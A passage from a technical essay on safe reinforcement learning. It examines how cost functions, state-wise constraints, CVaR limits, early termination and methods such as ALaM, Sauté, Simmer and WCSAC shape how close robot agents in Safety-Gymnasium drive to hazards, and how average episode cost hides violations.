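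A distance-based cost is harder to interpret, because an episode cost of 25 could come from 25 steps in a hazard or from 50 steps halfway into the outer zone without entering the hazard. The cost limit has to change along with the formula, or the new cost may allow more entries than the old one did.

### Constraints on every state

Instead of limiting an episode's total, the designer can require the robot to be safe at every step. For a single hazard, define

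$$h(x) = R - D(x)$$

where D(x) is the distance from the hazard's center when the robot is in state x. The value is positive inside the hazard and negative outside, and the requirement is that h never rises above zero. This removes the 25 free steps and with them the deliberate crossings. It does not remove the attraction of the edge, where h is exactly zero, so the best path in the example is still 2.040 meters long.

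The algorithm also has to look ahead. A robot moving at 1 meter per second that can brake at 2 meters per second squared needs 25 centimeters to stop. If it is 10 centimeters outside the hazard and heading inward, braking can no longer keep it out.

One way to capture this is to add up the future unsafe steps, discounted so that later ones count less:

$$F(x) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(x_t)$$

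Here c is the indicator cost and γ is the discount factor. F is zero exactly when the robot will never enter the hazard, whether its path passes 1 millimeter or 1 meter from the edge.

Methods based on reachability, which ask what states a system can get into, can use the highest value of h along the future path instead:

$$F(x) = \max_{t \ge 0}\, h(x_t)$$

If the robot will pass 3 centimeters from the edge, this F is −0.03. The designer could impose a 5-centimeter margin by requiring F to be at most −0.05, but a reachability method that only requires F to be at most zero still accepts a path along the edge.

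### ALaM and the penalty around a hazard

A constraint on every state needs a Lagrange multiplier for every state. Since a robot can be in infinitely many states, researchers train a neural network λ(x) to output the multiplier for each state x. The penalty can then be high near a hazard and zero in open space, whereas PPO-Lagrangian uses one multiplier for the whole task.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why such networks are hard to train. When training raises the multiplier at one point, it also changes the multiplier at nearby points, so the network can "erroneously over-penalize safe regions near hazards". Later updates may also erase the penalty inside a hazard, because the training data contains fewer examples from there once the agent avoids it.

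Zhang and colleagues give these as reasons for unstable training and do not measure how much farther from hazards the robots drove as a result. Over-penalizing would presumably make a robot stay farther from hazards. An unintended margin of 10 centimeters adds only 2.5% to the path in the example, but it could matter more where hazards are close together and the penalties keep the robot from driving between them.

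Their method, ALaM, adds a quadratic penalty that reacts to violations at once, as APPO does for a single multiplier. It also computes a target for the multiplier in each state and trains the network to match it:

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(x) = \max\big(0,\; \lambda(x) + \rho F(x)\big)$$

Here ρ is the penalty factor, and F is the discounted sum of future unsafe steps. Since F is never negative, the target could never be lower than the current multiplier, and a penalty raised by mistake would stay raised. In the experiments, Zhang and colleagues relaxed the constraint from F ≤ 0 to F ≤ 0.1 to avoid overly cautious agents. If F − 0.1 replaces F in the target, the multiplier can fall wherever F is below 0.1.

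The relaxed constraint still allows some violations. With the discount factor of 0.99, one unsafe step per 1,000, spread evenly over time, would give an F of 0.1. Allowing only that rate is about 25 times stricter than the usual cost limit.

Zhang and colleagues combined ALaM with SAC, an algorithm that reuses stored experience, and tested it on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds and 4 million steps per run. The combined method had the best overall balance of return and cost among the algorithms they compared. An earlier multiplier network oscillated strongly, and a version of ALaM that used ordinary gradient updates instead of the targets oscillated less strongly. In the Button tasks, the other algorithms either exceeded the allowed cost or became so cautious that they performed worse.

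The overall comparison rescales each task's scores between the lowest and highest results, so it shows which algorithms did better but not how many unsafe steps remained. It also doesn't report how far agents stayed from hazards.

In heat maps of the learned multipliers for the Goal task, ALaM's multipliers just outside the hazards rose with the robot's speed, because a faster robot needs more room to brake. They fell with speed inside the hazards, because a faster robot leaves sooner. The earlier network gave high multipliers almost everywhere at high speed, which fits the concern about over-penalizing. The maps do not show the robots' positions, so they do not establish that ALaM's agents stayed farther from hazards at higher speeds.

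A high multiplier outside a hazard is therefore the right penalty for a robot heading toward the hazard too fast to stop, but it may be needless for a slow robot in the same place.

### The case for indicator costs

An indicator cost is easy to understand and check because it counts unsafe steps in every task. A distance-based cost requires the designer to choose a shape and a scale, so costs would not be comparable between papers that used different shapes or scales.

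The objection that near misses go unpenalized also assumes that harm begins exactly at the hazard's edge. A factory may paint a line around a machine well outside the reach of its moving parts, so that standing just behind the line is safe. A robot that travels just outside such a line is behaving as intended. Ray and colleagues allow for other needs by making the cost functions configurable, and a designer who wants a larger margin can enlarge the hazard. In the example, increasing the radius from 0.2 to 0.3 meters makes the best path 2.091 meters long and keeps it 0.1 meters from the original edge.

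Enlarging hazards uses up space quickly. Eight non-overlapping hazards cover 11% of the level 1 Goal area if their radius is 0.2 meters, and 25% if it is 0.3 meters. The default settings in *engine.py* use a radius of 0.3 meters and keep the centers at least 0.8 meters apart, which leaves a gap of at least 0.2 meters between two hazards. Adding 0.1 meters to each radius would close the narrowest gaps.

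The 25 allowed steps also apply to the enlarged hazard, and an indicator cost is still the same in its outer ring as at its center, so a robot could use all 25 to drive straight through the original hazard. The designer can instead set two constraints, one that allows some steps in the outer ring and a much stricter one for the original hazard. Both costs remain simple counts, but the agent needs a second multiplier, and the designer still needs some idea of how accurately the robot can steer to choose the ring's width.

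## What average episode cost leaves out

A published cost of 24 is usually an average over episodes and over training runs with different random seeds, and often over the last epochs of training as well. Each average removes some information about how close the agent comes to the limit or how far it exceeds it.

### Three agents with the same average

The three agents below are invented. Each has an average episode cost of 24, so each satisfies a limit of 25.

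| Agent | Episode costs | Violation rate over episodes | Average excess when over the limit | Average cost of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 24 in every episode | 0% | none | 24 |
| Often slightly over | 28 in 80%, 8 in 20% | 80% | 3 | 28 |
| Rarely far over | 252 in 5%, 12 in 95% | 5% | 227 | 132 |

Episode costs are whole numbers, so an episode that exceeds the limit of 25 has a cost of at least 26. An agent with an average cost of 24 could therefore exceed the limit in anywhere from 0 to 92% of its episodes. The rate would be 92% if each episode over the limit had a cost of 26 and the rest had a cost of 0.

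How the last two agents compare depends on the harm unsafe steps cause. If each unsafe step wears a part down slightly, the two agents are equally bad. If a robot can survive 30 unsafe steps but not 200, the third agent is much worse, despite its low violation rate.

### Final policies that average under 25 but often exceed it

Zhang and colleagues' ADRC-Lagrangian paper gives both average costs and violation rates for final policies on two velocity tasks with a cost limit of 25.

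| Task | Algorithm | Average episode cost | Violation rate over episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | PPO with PID | 22.4 | 28.0% |
| Swimmer | PPO with ADRC | 16.8 | 14.2% |
| Swimmer | TRPO with PID | 21.3 | 37.9% |
| Swimmer | TRPO with ADRC | 19.0 | 12.2% |
| Hopper | PPO with PID | 48.2 | 30.0% |
| Hopper | PPO with ADRC | 8.2 | 24.6% |
| Hopper | TRPO with PID | 18.7 | 29.8% |
| Hopper | TRPO with ADRC | 12.9 | 11.0% |

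As in the training results, the violation rate is a share of episodes, not epochs. The paper does not report how many test episodes or seeds the rate covers, so the percentages may be imprecise.

Of the two PID agents on Swimmer, the TRPO agent has the lower average cost, but it exceeds the limit in 38% of its episodes, compared with 28% for the PPO agent.

The Hopper results are more extreme. PPO with ADRC averages only 8.2, about a third of the limit of 25, yet almost a quarter of its episodes exceed the limit. Those episodes cost at least 26 each and contribute at least 6.4 to the average, so the other three quarters must average less than 2.5. The agent's episodes are either almost perfectly safe or over the limit, and very few cost close to 8.2.

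PPO with PID has the opposite problem on Hopper. Its average of 48.2 suggests an agent that has failed to learn the constraint, but 70% of its episodes are within the limit. Even if all of those cost exactly 25, the remaining 30% would have to average

$$\frac{48.2 - 0.7 \times 25}{0.3} \approx 102$$

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, criticize the field for reporting mean episode cost without the distribution. They instead use the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). They call a policy tail-safe if its CVaR is within the limit, and they test five standard algorithms this way on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks.

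The velocity results above are enough to apply the same standard to those policies. If more than 10% of a policy's episodes exceed the limit, then all of its worst 10% do, and so does their average. All eight policies in the table have violation rates above 10%, so none is tail-safe by this standard, although seven have an average cost below 25.

### How often and how far

A violation rate counts an episode with a cost of 26 the same as one with a cost of 600. To include the size of violations, researchers can average the excess over all episodes, counting episodes within the limit as zero:

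$$\text{excess per episode} = \text{violation rate} \times \text{average excess of violating episodes}$$

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports both sides of this equation for agents that adapt from one episode to the next without retraining. On an Ant task, the method A-Lag exceeded its limit about half as often as another method, Safe AD (18.4% of episodes compared with 35.6%). But A-Lag's violating episodes exceeded the limit by about 12 on average, compared with 6 for Safe AD, so both methods had an excess per episode of about 2.2.

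Zhang and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a separate evaluation of TRPO agents on Swimmer, which included a test with noise added to the environment. The last column below is the product of the two columns before it.

| Controller | Average episode cost | Violation rate over episodes | Average excess of violating episodes | Excess per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 23.1 | 39.8% | 6.2 | 2.5 |
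| ADRC | 18.4 | 12.1% | 11.4 | 1.4 |
| ADRC, with noise | 18.0 | 27.6% | 14.5 | 4.0 |

PID often breaks the limit by a small amount, while ADRC breaks it less often but by more. Adding noise to ADRC's environment slightly lowers the average cost but nearly triples the excess over the limit per episode, so someone comparing only average costs would conclude that the noise had not affected safety.

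Zhang and colleagues define "violation magnitude" as the average excess of violating episodes. The evaluation above fits that definition, but the figure in their training results must be an average over all episodes. In one Car Push run with PID, 66% of episodes exceeded the limit of 25, the magnitude was 24.9 and the average cost was 46.8. If the violating episodes had exceeded the limit by 24.9 on average, their average cost would have been 49.9. The other 34% would then have had to average about 41, which is impossible for episodes within the limit. Dividing 24.9 by 0.66 gives an average excess of about 38 per violating episode, about 50% more than the reported figure.

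### Reading 20.8 ± 35.8

Many tables also give a standard deviation after the ± sign, which could show that costs are uneven. In OmniSafe's on-policy results, PPO-Lagrangian has a cost of 20.8 ± 35.78 on the Point robot's level 1 Button task.

If episode costs followed a normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation, 28% of them would be negative. Cost cannot be negative, so the distribution must be lopsided, with many low values and a few very high ones. The two numbers also put a floor under the highest one. Every cost C lies between 0 and the largest cost M, so C² is never more than M × C. Averaging both sides gives

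$$\sigma^2 + \mu^2 \le M\mu, \qquad \text{so} \qquad M \ge \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu} = 20.8 + \frac{35.78^2}{20.8} \approx 82$$

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. At least one episode therefore had a cost of 82 or more, over three times the limit.

The mean and standard deviation do not determine how many episodes exceeded the cost limit. An agent with a cost of 20.8 ± 35.8 could have a cost of 0 in three quarters of its episodes and about 82 in the rest, which is a violation rate of 25%. It could also have a cost of about 16 in 49 episodes out of 50 and about 271 in the last one, which is a violation rate of 2%.

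This reading assumes that the ± measures variation across individual episodes, but the table's caption does not define it. The caption of a neighboring table, for algorithms without constraints, describes the mean and standard deviation of 10 evaluations that include several random seeds. The table for safe algorithms probably follows the same convention, but "10 evaluations" could mean 10 single episodes per seed or 10 averages.

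Other entries suggest that the convention for ± may differ between columns. PPO with PID has a cost of 23.50 ± 1.22 on the Car robot's level 2 Goal task. Random layouts should make the cost of single episodes vary by much more than 1.22, so this ± looks like the spread of averages.

If the ± on the Button task describes the averages of five seeds, the variation is between training runs. One run could average about 90 while the other four average less than 5. The minimum possible cost of the worst episode hardly changes, since a run that averages 90 must include an episode with a cost of at least 90. But most agents would then be safe and one would be dangerous nearly all the time, rather than every agent being occasionally dangerous, so a developer who tests each agent before using it could discard the bad one.

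### Safe seeds that do nothing

A few seeds can also make a method look safer than it is. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tests a version of PPO-Lagrangian with an extra reward from a model that relates images to text. The agents drive in the MetaDrive simulator with a cost limit of 25. On the hardest of three levels, the extra reward reduced the violation rate in test episodes from 39.2% to 26.0%.

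However, 28.6% of the new method's episodes had zero cost and very low return because the agent barely drove, compared with 5.2% for ordinary PPO-Lagrangian. The passive episodes were concentrated in two of the ten training seeds, so part of the improvement may come from two agents that learned to stay still. The average cost and violation rate would not have shown this without the returns for each seed.

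*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows a fuller protocol. It trains each method with ten seeds and uses ten test episodes at a time to choose one saved policy per seed. It then runs each chosen policy for 1,000 fresh episodes, because a policy chosen for good results on ten episodes was probably a little lucky on those ten. Besides averages, the paper reports the share of safe episodes, the largest violation in all 10,000 episodes and the safety rate of the worst seed. It counts an episode as safe only if every state satisfies every constraint, a stricter definition than in most Safety-Gymnasium work.

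A test with few episodes can't rule out rare violations. If an agent has no violations in 50 independent episodes, its true violation rate could still be as high as 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 1,000 episodes without a violation, the upper bound is 0.3%. Statistics about rare bad episodes therefore require far more than the roughly 50 episodes that many of OmniSafe's published costs seem to be based on.

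### OmniSafe's case study

For some algorithms, OmniSafe's case study plots the distributions of reward and cost across all training episodes, pooled over five seeds. It compares the cost plots by their "extremes", meaning the largest violations, and their "distributions", meaning how often cost stays below the limit.

PPO-Lagrangian had larger extremes in episode cost, and more of its episodes exceeded the limit. PID control markedly reduced the extremes, and CUP kept most of its episodes under the limit. Sauté, which shows the agent how much of its cost limit remains, had smaller extremes and a safer distribution of costs. In a second comparison, the penalty method P3O exceeded the limit in a smaller share of episodes than PPO-Lagrangian but earned slightly less reward.

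The plots omit points more than three standard deviations from the mean, so they leave out some of the extremes being compared. This filter would remove about one point in 400 from a normal distribution, but episode costs are much more lopsided. In the example with 49 episodes at about 16 and one at about 271, it would remove the bad episode, leaving a maximum of about 16 in the plot. In theory, the filter can remove almost 10% of an agent's episodes from the high end alone.

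The filter may also affect algorithms unequally. If the developers applied it to each algorithm separately, the cutoff would be higher for an algorithm with widely scattered costs than for one with steady costs, so a cost of 100 could stay in one plot and be removed from another. The ranking of the extremes is still plausible because it agrees with the theory of PID control and the experiments by Stooke and colleagues, but the plots don't reliably show the worst episode of any algorithm.

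Pooling episodes from all of training also makes a wide cost distribution ambiguous. Each policy's cost may vary widely from episode to episode, or each policy may have a steady cost while training alternates between low-cost and high-cost policies. Telling these apart requires plotting cost against training time.

### The case for the cost rate

Ray and colleagues measured safety during training by the cost rate, or cost per training step. They called this choice "potentially controversial" but argued that a lower cost rate means fewer unsafe things happened and that, unlike total cost, the rate can be compared between runs of different lengths. They also preferred it to measures that count only cost above the limit, because they considered all unsafe steps risky.

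Cost rate, the average cost per step over all of training, can hide early harm if the run is long enough. Suppose an agent averages a cost of 100 per 1,000-step episode over its first million steps and 15 from then on. After two million steps its cost rate is 0.0575, more than twice the 0.025 that corresponds to a limit of 25. After ten million it is 0.0235, which is within the limit even though the agent took just as many unsafe steps early on.

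A run with large swings in cost can also have the same cost rate as a run with constant cost. Ray and colleagues considered the first run "clearly less desirable" because it is unstable, but judged the cost rate a good measure on balance.

Their defense and this admission are in tension. If equal sums of cost mean equal risk, the two runs did the same amount of harm during training, and the swings should not matter. They still matter because the developer ends up with whichever policy the last update produced. The cost rate was not designed to measure this. The swings also matter if harm grows faster than cost, so that one episode with 50 unsafe steps is worse than two with 25 each. But then equal sums no longer mean equal risk, and the main argument for the cost rate weakens.

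The cost rate is a reasonable measure of total harm during training, then, but it needs a companion that measures stability.

### Violation frequency, time to safety and reward preservation

Belouadah and colleagues proposed three such measures along with CSPO:

- Violation frequency is the share of epochs whose average cost exceeds the limit, after the first 30% of training.
- Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the average cost is back within the limit.
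- Reward preservation is the return after this recovery divided by the return before it. A value of 0.8 means that the agent lost a fifth of its return.

Violation frequency and time to safety are most informative together. On the HalfCheetah velocity task, PPO-Lagrangian and PPO with PID exceeded the limit in nearly the same number of epochs per run, about 110 and 118. But PPO-Lagrangian took 26 epochs on average to get back under the limit, while PID took 9. PPO-Lagrangian evidently had a few long violations and PID had many short ones, as the oscillator theory would predict for a damped controller.

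Reward preservation was close to 1 in most cases, so it distinguished few of the algorithms. Hopper was an exception, with PPO-Lagrangian at 0.82 and CSPO at 1.00.

All three measures use the average cost over an epoch of 20 full-length episodes. An epoch in which ten episodes cost 0 and ten cost 49 has an average of 24.5 and counts as safe. The measures therefore show how cost varies between epochs, but not how it varies between episodes within an epoch.

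The difference can be large. Suppose episode costs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, which makes the standard deviation of a 20-episode average about 2.2. (The numbers are invented.)

| True average cost | Violation rate over episodes | Violation rate over epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 31% | 1% |
| 25 | 50% | 50% |
| 27 | 58% | 81% |

The share of epochs that exceed the limit makes violations look rare when an agent's average cost is slightly under the limit, and nearly constant when it is slightly over. The Swimmer policies' 28% and 38% are shares of episodes, so they aren't directly comparable with the roughly 35% of epochs in which PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on Ant.

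Chance also sets a minimum for time to safety. If an unchanging policy's true average cost is exactly 25, each epoch has a probability of about one half of being over the limit, and violations last two epochs on average. CSPO's time to safety of 3.1 epochs on the Point robot's Goal task is not far above this. PPO-Lagrangian's 7.1 epochs and FOCOPS's 21.5 are too long to result from chance alone, and indicate that true average cost stayed high for a while.

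None of the three measures reflects how far the cost exceeds the limit, so an epoch with an average of 25.1 counts as much as one with an average of 250.

### Inside one episode

The episode cost is a sum, so it does not show where the unsafe steps happened or what the agent was doing. Zhang and colleagues recorded the positions of three TRPO agents on the Car robot's Circle task. The robot earns reward for driving around a circle with a radius of 1.5 meters. Its cost is 1 whenever it leaves the circle or crosses one of two walls, 1.125 meters to either side of the center.

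In a single test episode of 5,000 steps, the agent with the plain multiplier had 496 unsafe steps, the PID agent 320 and the ADRC agent 132. The agent with the plain multiplier avoided the walls but drove outside the circle on an elliptical path, while the PID agent generally stayed inside the circle but kept crossing the walls. If the walls were real and the circle only a painted line, the PID agent would be the more dangerous of the two, despite its lower cost.

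These counts come to about 99, 64 and 26 unsafe steps per 1,000. During training, the same three methods averaged 25.5, 24.2 and 16.2 per 1,000-step episode on this task. One episode per agent is too little evidence to explain the gap, and the test episode was five times as long as those in training. Still, an average near 25 over all of training may not describe the final policy.

The Circle task also directly rewards staying close to the limit, because the reward is highest when the robot drives exactly on the circle, where cost begins. An agent that does well will stay near the circle wherever the walls allow, and its cost alone would not show whether it kept a margin of 1 centimeter or 20.

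### Statistics that would show closeness

Researchers could calculate all of the following from logs of cost, return, position and speed, without retraining any agents:

- **Violation rate over test episodes, with the number of episodes:** how often one run of the task breaks the limit.
- **Average excess of violating episodes, and the largest single cost:** whether violations are slight or severe, with no outliers removed.
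- **Average cost of the worst 10% of episodes:** whether a low average depends on many easy layouts that offset a few bad ones.
- **Cost, violation rate over episodes and return for each seed:** whether a few failed or passive agents account for the result.
- **Highest and lowest epoch cost late in training, with time to safety:** how much the final policy depends on when training stopped.
- **Longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, and the greatest depth in a hazard or highest speed:** whether a cost of 25 comes from many brief slips or one long, deliberate violation.
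- **The 5th percentile of distance to the nearest hazard over steps with zero cost, or the 95th percentile of speed as a share of the speed limit:** how small a physical margin the agent keeps while it is not violating anything.

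## Limits on each episode and on the worst episodes

A limit on average cost lets an agent offset a bad episode with several good ones. Some methods prevent this by limiting the cost of every episode, or the average cost of the worst ones. A developer can also keep the usual constraint and train with a lower limit. These changes mostly give the agent a different limit to settle at, though some also leave a margin in average cost.

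### Stopping the episode at 25

With early termination, the simulator ends an episode as soon as its cost reaches the limit. OmniSafe's on-policy results include two algorithms that use early termination, one based on PPO and the other on TRPO. In 10 of their 16 navigation results, the average episode cost is 25.00 ± 0.00.

The simulator stops each episode after 25 unsafe steps, so the average can be 25.00 only if the agents reached that cutoff in every test episode. The average is therefore not evidence of careful driving.

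The early-terminated agents still learned something. The table covers the five tasks in which early-terminated TRPO has a cost of 25.00. The first column of returns gives an estimate of what unconstrained TRPO would earn if the simulator stopped it at the same point, assuming its reward and cost build up evenly over the episode.

| Task | Unconstrained TRPO, stopped at 25 (estimate) | Early-terminated TRPO | TRPO-Lagrangian (cost) |
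|---|---|---|---|
| Car Button, level 1 | 1.6 | 4.3 | −0.4 (37.5) |
| Car Button, level 2 | 1.6 | 5.1 | −1.7 (20.4) |
| Point Button, level 1 | 5.7 | 9.5 | 6.9 (31.2) |
| Point Goal, level 2 | 3.2 | 8.6 | 4.6 (26.0) |
| Point Button, level 2 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 5.4 (25.1) |

Early-terminated TRPO earned 1.7 to 3.1 times the estimate, so it probably got more reward from each unsafe step. It also earned more than TRPO-Lagrangian, which had the full 1,000 steps. The Point robot's returns are uncertain, with standard deviations of 7 to 10.

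In four of the six velocity tasks, the same two algorithms finish with costs between 0 and 3.5. An agent that breaks the speed limit for 25 steps loses the reward from the rest of the episode. It can avoid this by running slightly slower, while a robot surrounded by hazards has no equally easy way to avoid losing reward.

Early termination guarantees that no episode's cost exceeds 25, which a limit on the average cost cannot do. The guarantee applies to a real robot only if something can stop the robot and stopping is safe. A delivery cart can usually shut down where it is, but a drone that shut down in flight would fall.

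### Sauté

An ordinary policy acts on the robot's current sensor readings and has no record of how many unsafe steps came before. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the cost that the episode may still incur to the agent's observations. It also requires every episode to stay within the limit, whereas the usual constraint applies only to the average across episodes.

*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), a later paper from the same group, illustrates why the agent needs this information. Two routes to a goal pass through a hazard and cross each other. Either route stays within the limit, but a robot that switches routes at the crossing may exceed it. The robot's position at the crossing is the same whichever route it took to get there.

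In the Sauté code of OmniSafe (2023), the fraction of the allowance left, z, starts at 1 and changes at every step:

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t/B}{\gamma}, \qquad \tilde r_t = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } z_{t+1} > 0 \\ r_{\text{unsafe}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

B is the allowance, c is the cost, γ is a discount factor, and r_unsafe is a fixed value of zero or less that replaces the task reward once the allowance runs out. With B = 25 and γ = 1, ten unsafe steps leave z at 0.6, and the 25th unsafe step triggers r_unsafe.

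The ideal agent still benefits from using the allowance wherever unsafe steps earn reward. In easy layouts it gains nothing from such steps, so its cost ends below B, and it cannot carry the unused allowance over to a harder layout. Its average cost is therefore below B when layouts vary and can be close to B when all episodes are similar.

Showing the agent its allowance can also bring it closer to the limit. Sootla and colleagues trained a controller to balance a double pendulum and then removed the allowance from its observations while keeping the penalty. Costs fell well below the limit and performance got much worse. In their words, the policy "hedges its bets by not using the whole safety budget".

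In their Safety Gym test, Sootla and colleagues set the limit to the average cost of unconstrained TRPO, so the remaining problem was variation between episodes. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO lowered the average cost but regularly exceeded the limit in individual episodes. Sauté exceeded it in only a few episodes. Most of its episodes had returns as high as TRPO-Lagrangian's, but a few poor ones lowered its average return.

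OmniSafe's navigation results are much worse. In the Button tasks, all 16 returns for Sauté and its successor Simmer are negative, from −0.6 to −3.1, so a robot that never moved would have earned a higher return. Five of the eight results for the Car robot in these tasks have an average cost between 47 and 75.

The reward rule may explain both failures. Once the allowance runs out, the agent receives the same penalty whatever it does, so it has no reason to leave a hazard and learns nothing about the task. Unconstrained PPO has a cost of 374 in the Car robot's level 1 Button task, so an agent that behaved like it would use up an allowance of 25 in the first 7% of the episode. Early termination avoids this problem because a new episode begins immediately.

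### Simmer and the costs near 16

Sauté does not prevent violations during training. Simmer tries to reduce them by starting with a strict allowance and raising it toward the target. Sootla and colleagues had noticed that lower allowances usually led to smaller bursts of cost. One version of Simmer adjusts the allowance with a controller:

$$B_{k+1} = B_k + \text{clip}\Big(K_P\, e_k + K_I \sum_i e_i,\; -\delta,\; \delta\Big), \qquad e_k = B_k^{\text{ref}} - \text{cost}_k$$

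B_k^ref is the scheduled allowance for epoch k, the sum covers recent epochs, and δ is the largest change allowed in one epoch. The allowance rises when cost is below the schedule and falls when cost is above it. Because the schedule ends at the target, the extra strictness Simmer adds is mostly temporary.

In OmniSafe's velocity results, many of the final costs are nearly the same:

| Task | PPO-Sauté | PPO-Simmer | TRPO-Simmer | TRPO-Sauté |
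|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.8 | 16.2 | 16.5 | 8.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 16.2 | 16.1 | 16.4 | 7.6 |
| Hopper | 17.9 | 17.0 | 16.3 | 10.4 |
| Walker2d | 18.9 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 13.2 |
| Humanoid | 17.1 | 11.1 | 13.0 | 15.8 |
| Swimmer | 3.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 10.2 |

Eleven of the 24 costs are between 16.1 and 17.2, and ten of those have a standard deviation below 1. PPO-Lagrangian's standard deviations in these tasks range from 4 to 19.

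These costs do not necessarily show a margin of about 8 below a limit of 25. OmniSafe's code takes the Sauté allowance from a separate setting, safety_budget, and the Simmer code in OmniSafe (2023) adds a second setting, upper_budget, as a ceiling. The label "cost_limit=25.00" on the results does not establish the value of either setting.

The discount factor further complicates the comparison because the code scales the allowance to account for discounting. With an illustrative γ of 0.999 and a nominal allowance of 25, the agent would use up its allowance after 16 unsafe steps if they all came at the start of an episode, 43 if they all came at the end, and 25 if they were spread evenly. A body running at a steady speed should be close to the even case, so discounting alone probably does not explain a cost of 16.

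Ant and Hopper have very different bodies, so their agents are unlikely to have reached the same margin by chance. These agents more likely had an allowance below 25 and settled near it, but confirming this requires the settings used for each run. TRPO-Sauté's costs of about 8 in two tasks could mean that the allowance was even lower or that the agents didn't use all of it.

### Conditional value at risk

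A less strict alternative limits CVaR, the average cost of the worst episodes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} q(u)\,du$$

Here α is the share of episodes that count as the worst, and a share u of all episodes have a cost of q(u) or less. Suppose ten episodes cost 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 40 and 110. Their average is 20, which is within a limit of 25. The worst 20% average 75, and the worst 10% is the single episode at 110.

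An agent that maximizes reward under a limit on CVaR has a reason to raise CVaR, rather than average cost, to the limit. The more cost varies between episodes, the further the average then falls below the limit. If costs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes is 1.755σ above the mean. Under a CVaR limit of 25, the mean can therefore be 21.5 if σ is 2, but only 16.2 if σ is 5. An agent with the same cost in every episode could average 25.

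Yang, Simão and colleagues applied this idea to the algorithm SAC in 2021, producing worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC). For each state and action, WCSAC predicts the mean and variance of future cost and penalizes the tail of a normal distribution with that mean and variance. A predicted mean of 15 with a standard deviation of 10 gives a tail estimate of about 33, so WCSAC can penalize an action whose expected cost is well within the limit.

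WCSAC predicts the tail of the cost distribution, but this does not guarantee control over that tail. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that WCSAC can fail to find a policy that satisfies its constraint in complex environments. The paper uses a modified version of WCSAC for its Safety-Gymnasium comparisons.

Tetteh and Fleming tested their own implementation of WCSAC on four velocity tasks, alongside OQ-SAC, a method they adapted from that 2025 paper. OQ-SAC predicts a range of possible costs without assuming a normal distribution and explores optimistically. The CVaR figures cover the worst 10% of 100 test episodes, averaged over seeds.

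| Task | WCSAC return | WCSAC CVaR | OQ-SAC return | OQ-SAC CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,756 | 0 | 2,868 | 0 |
| Ant | −683 | 4.5 | 2,656 | 0.9 |
| Walker2d | 481 | 34.3 | 1,617 | 10.7 |
| Hopper | 1,016 | 179.8 | 877 | 1.0 |

WCSAC kept CVaR at or below 25 on HalfCheetah and Ant, but its Ant agents failed at the task. Tetteh and Fleming used a fixed weight on cost, whereas the original WCSAC adjusts the weight with a Lagrange multiplier, so these results may not reflect how well the original performs.

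OQ-SAC stayed below the limit, with an average cost of 2.4 or less in all four tasks, probably because it also uses a fixed weight, which does not fall when cost is low. Cost was also low without the CVaR term. A variant that penalized predicted average cost instead had a CVaR of 0 on HalfCheetah and 0.5 on Hopper, where it also earned a higher return than the full method.

None of the methods in the main comparison kept CVaR at or below 25 on the four navigation tasks. On the Point robot's Push task, OQ-SAC had an average cost of 20 but a CVaR of 204. Tetteh and Fleming also tried four stronger kinds of constraint on the Point robot's level 1 Goal task, including Sauté-style allowances and a multiplier based on the worst recent episodes. As the penalties grew, returns approached zero while CVaR stayed above about 130.

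Their explanation is that the tail can be controlled when an agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. In the Point robot's level 1 Button task, only 7% of OQ-SAC's episodes were within the limit, although some of these safe episodes had high returns. But these agents trained for at most a million steps, a tenth as many as in OmniSafe's on-policy experiments, so more training might have helped.

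The ten early-terminated results with a cost of 25.00, some of them on the same navigation tasks, satisfy the CVaR limit because the simulator stopped every episode when its cost reached 25. They are therefore weak evidence of how the agents would have behaved if the episodes had continued.

### Training with a lower limit

The simplest change is to train with a limit below 25 and test against 25. As with the methods discussed earlier, this leaves a margin between the average and 25, but the agent stays as close to its training limit as before.

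The training limit needed depends on the purpose. Because cost is never negative, the worst 10% of episodes can average at most ten times the overall mean. A policy with a true average cost of 2.5 therefore has a CVaR of at most 25. Some navigation agents come close to this maximum. For OQ-SAC on the Point robot's Push task, nearly all the cost came from the worst 10% of episodes.

Tetteh and Fleming trained SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 25, 10 and 5, using one seed. Among the SAC-Lagrangian agents with a CVaR within 25, the best return was 1,693 on HalfCheetah, from training with a limit of 10, and 1,000 on Hopper, from training with a limit of 5. The best such PPO-Lagrangian agent on Hopper had a return of 1,319, also with a limit of 5, but none of the three limits kept PPO-Lagrangian's CVaR within 25 on HalfCheetah.

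The HalfCheetah return of 1,693 is far below the 2,868 that OQ-SAC reached at zero cost, so safety did not require losing that much reward. When Tetteh and Fleming tried seven fixed weights on cost in OQ-SAC, several kept CVaR within 25 with a return near 2,900.

OmniSafe's results also suggest that agents can keep costs low in the velocity tasks without losing much reward. On Ant, TRPO-Lagrangian has a return of 3,042 at a cost of 19.5, and early-terminated TRPO has a return of 3,053 at a cost of 0.4. On HalfCheetah, early-terminated TRPO has an 11% lower return than TRPO-Lagrangian, but the difference is smaller than the standard deviation of its results.

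Controlling the worst episodes seems to require giving up much more reward in navigation tasks, judging by how returns collapsed under stronger constraints. The amount is hard to measure because those agents lost their reward without bringing their worst episodes under control.

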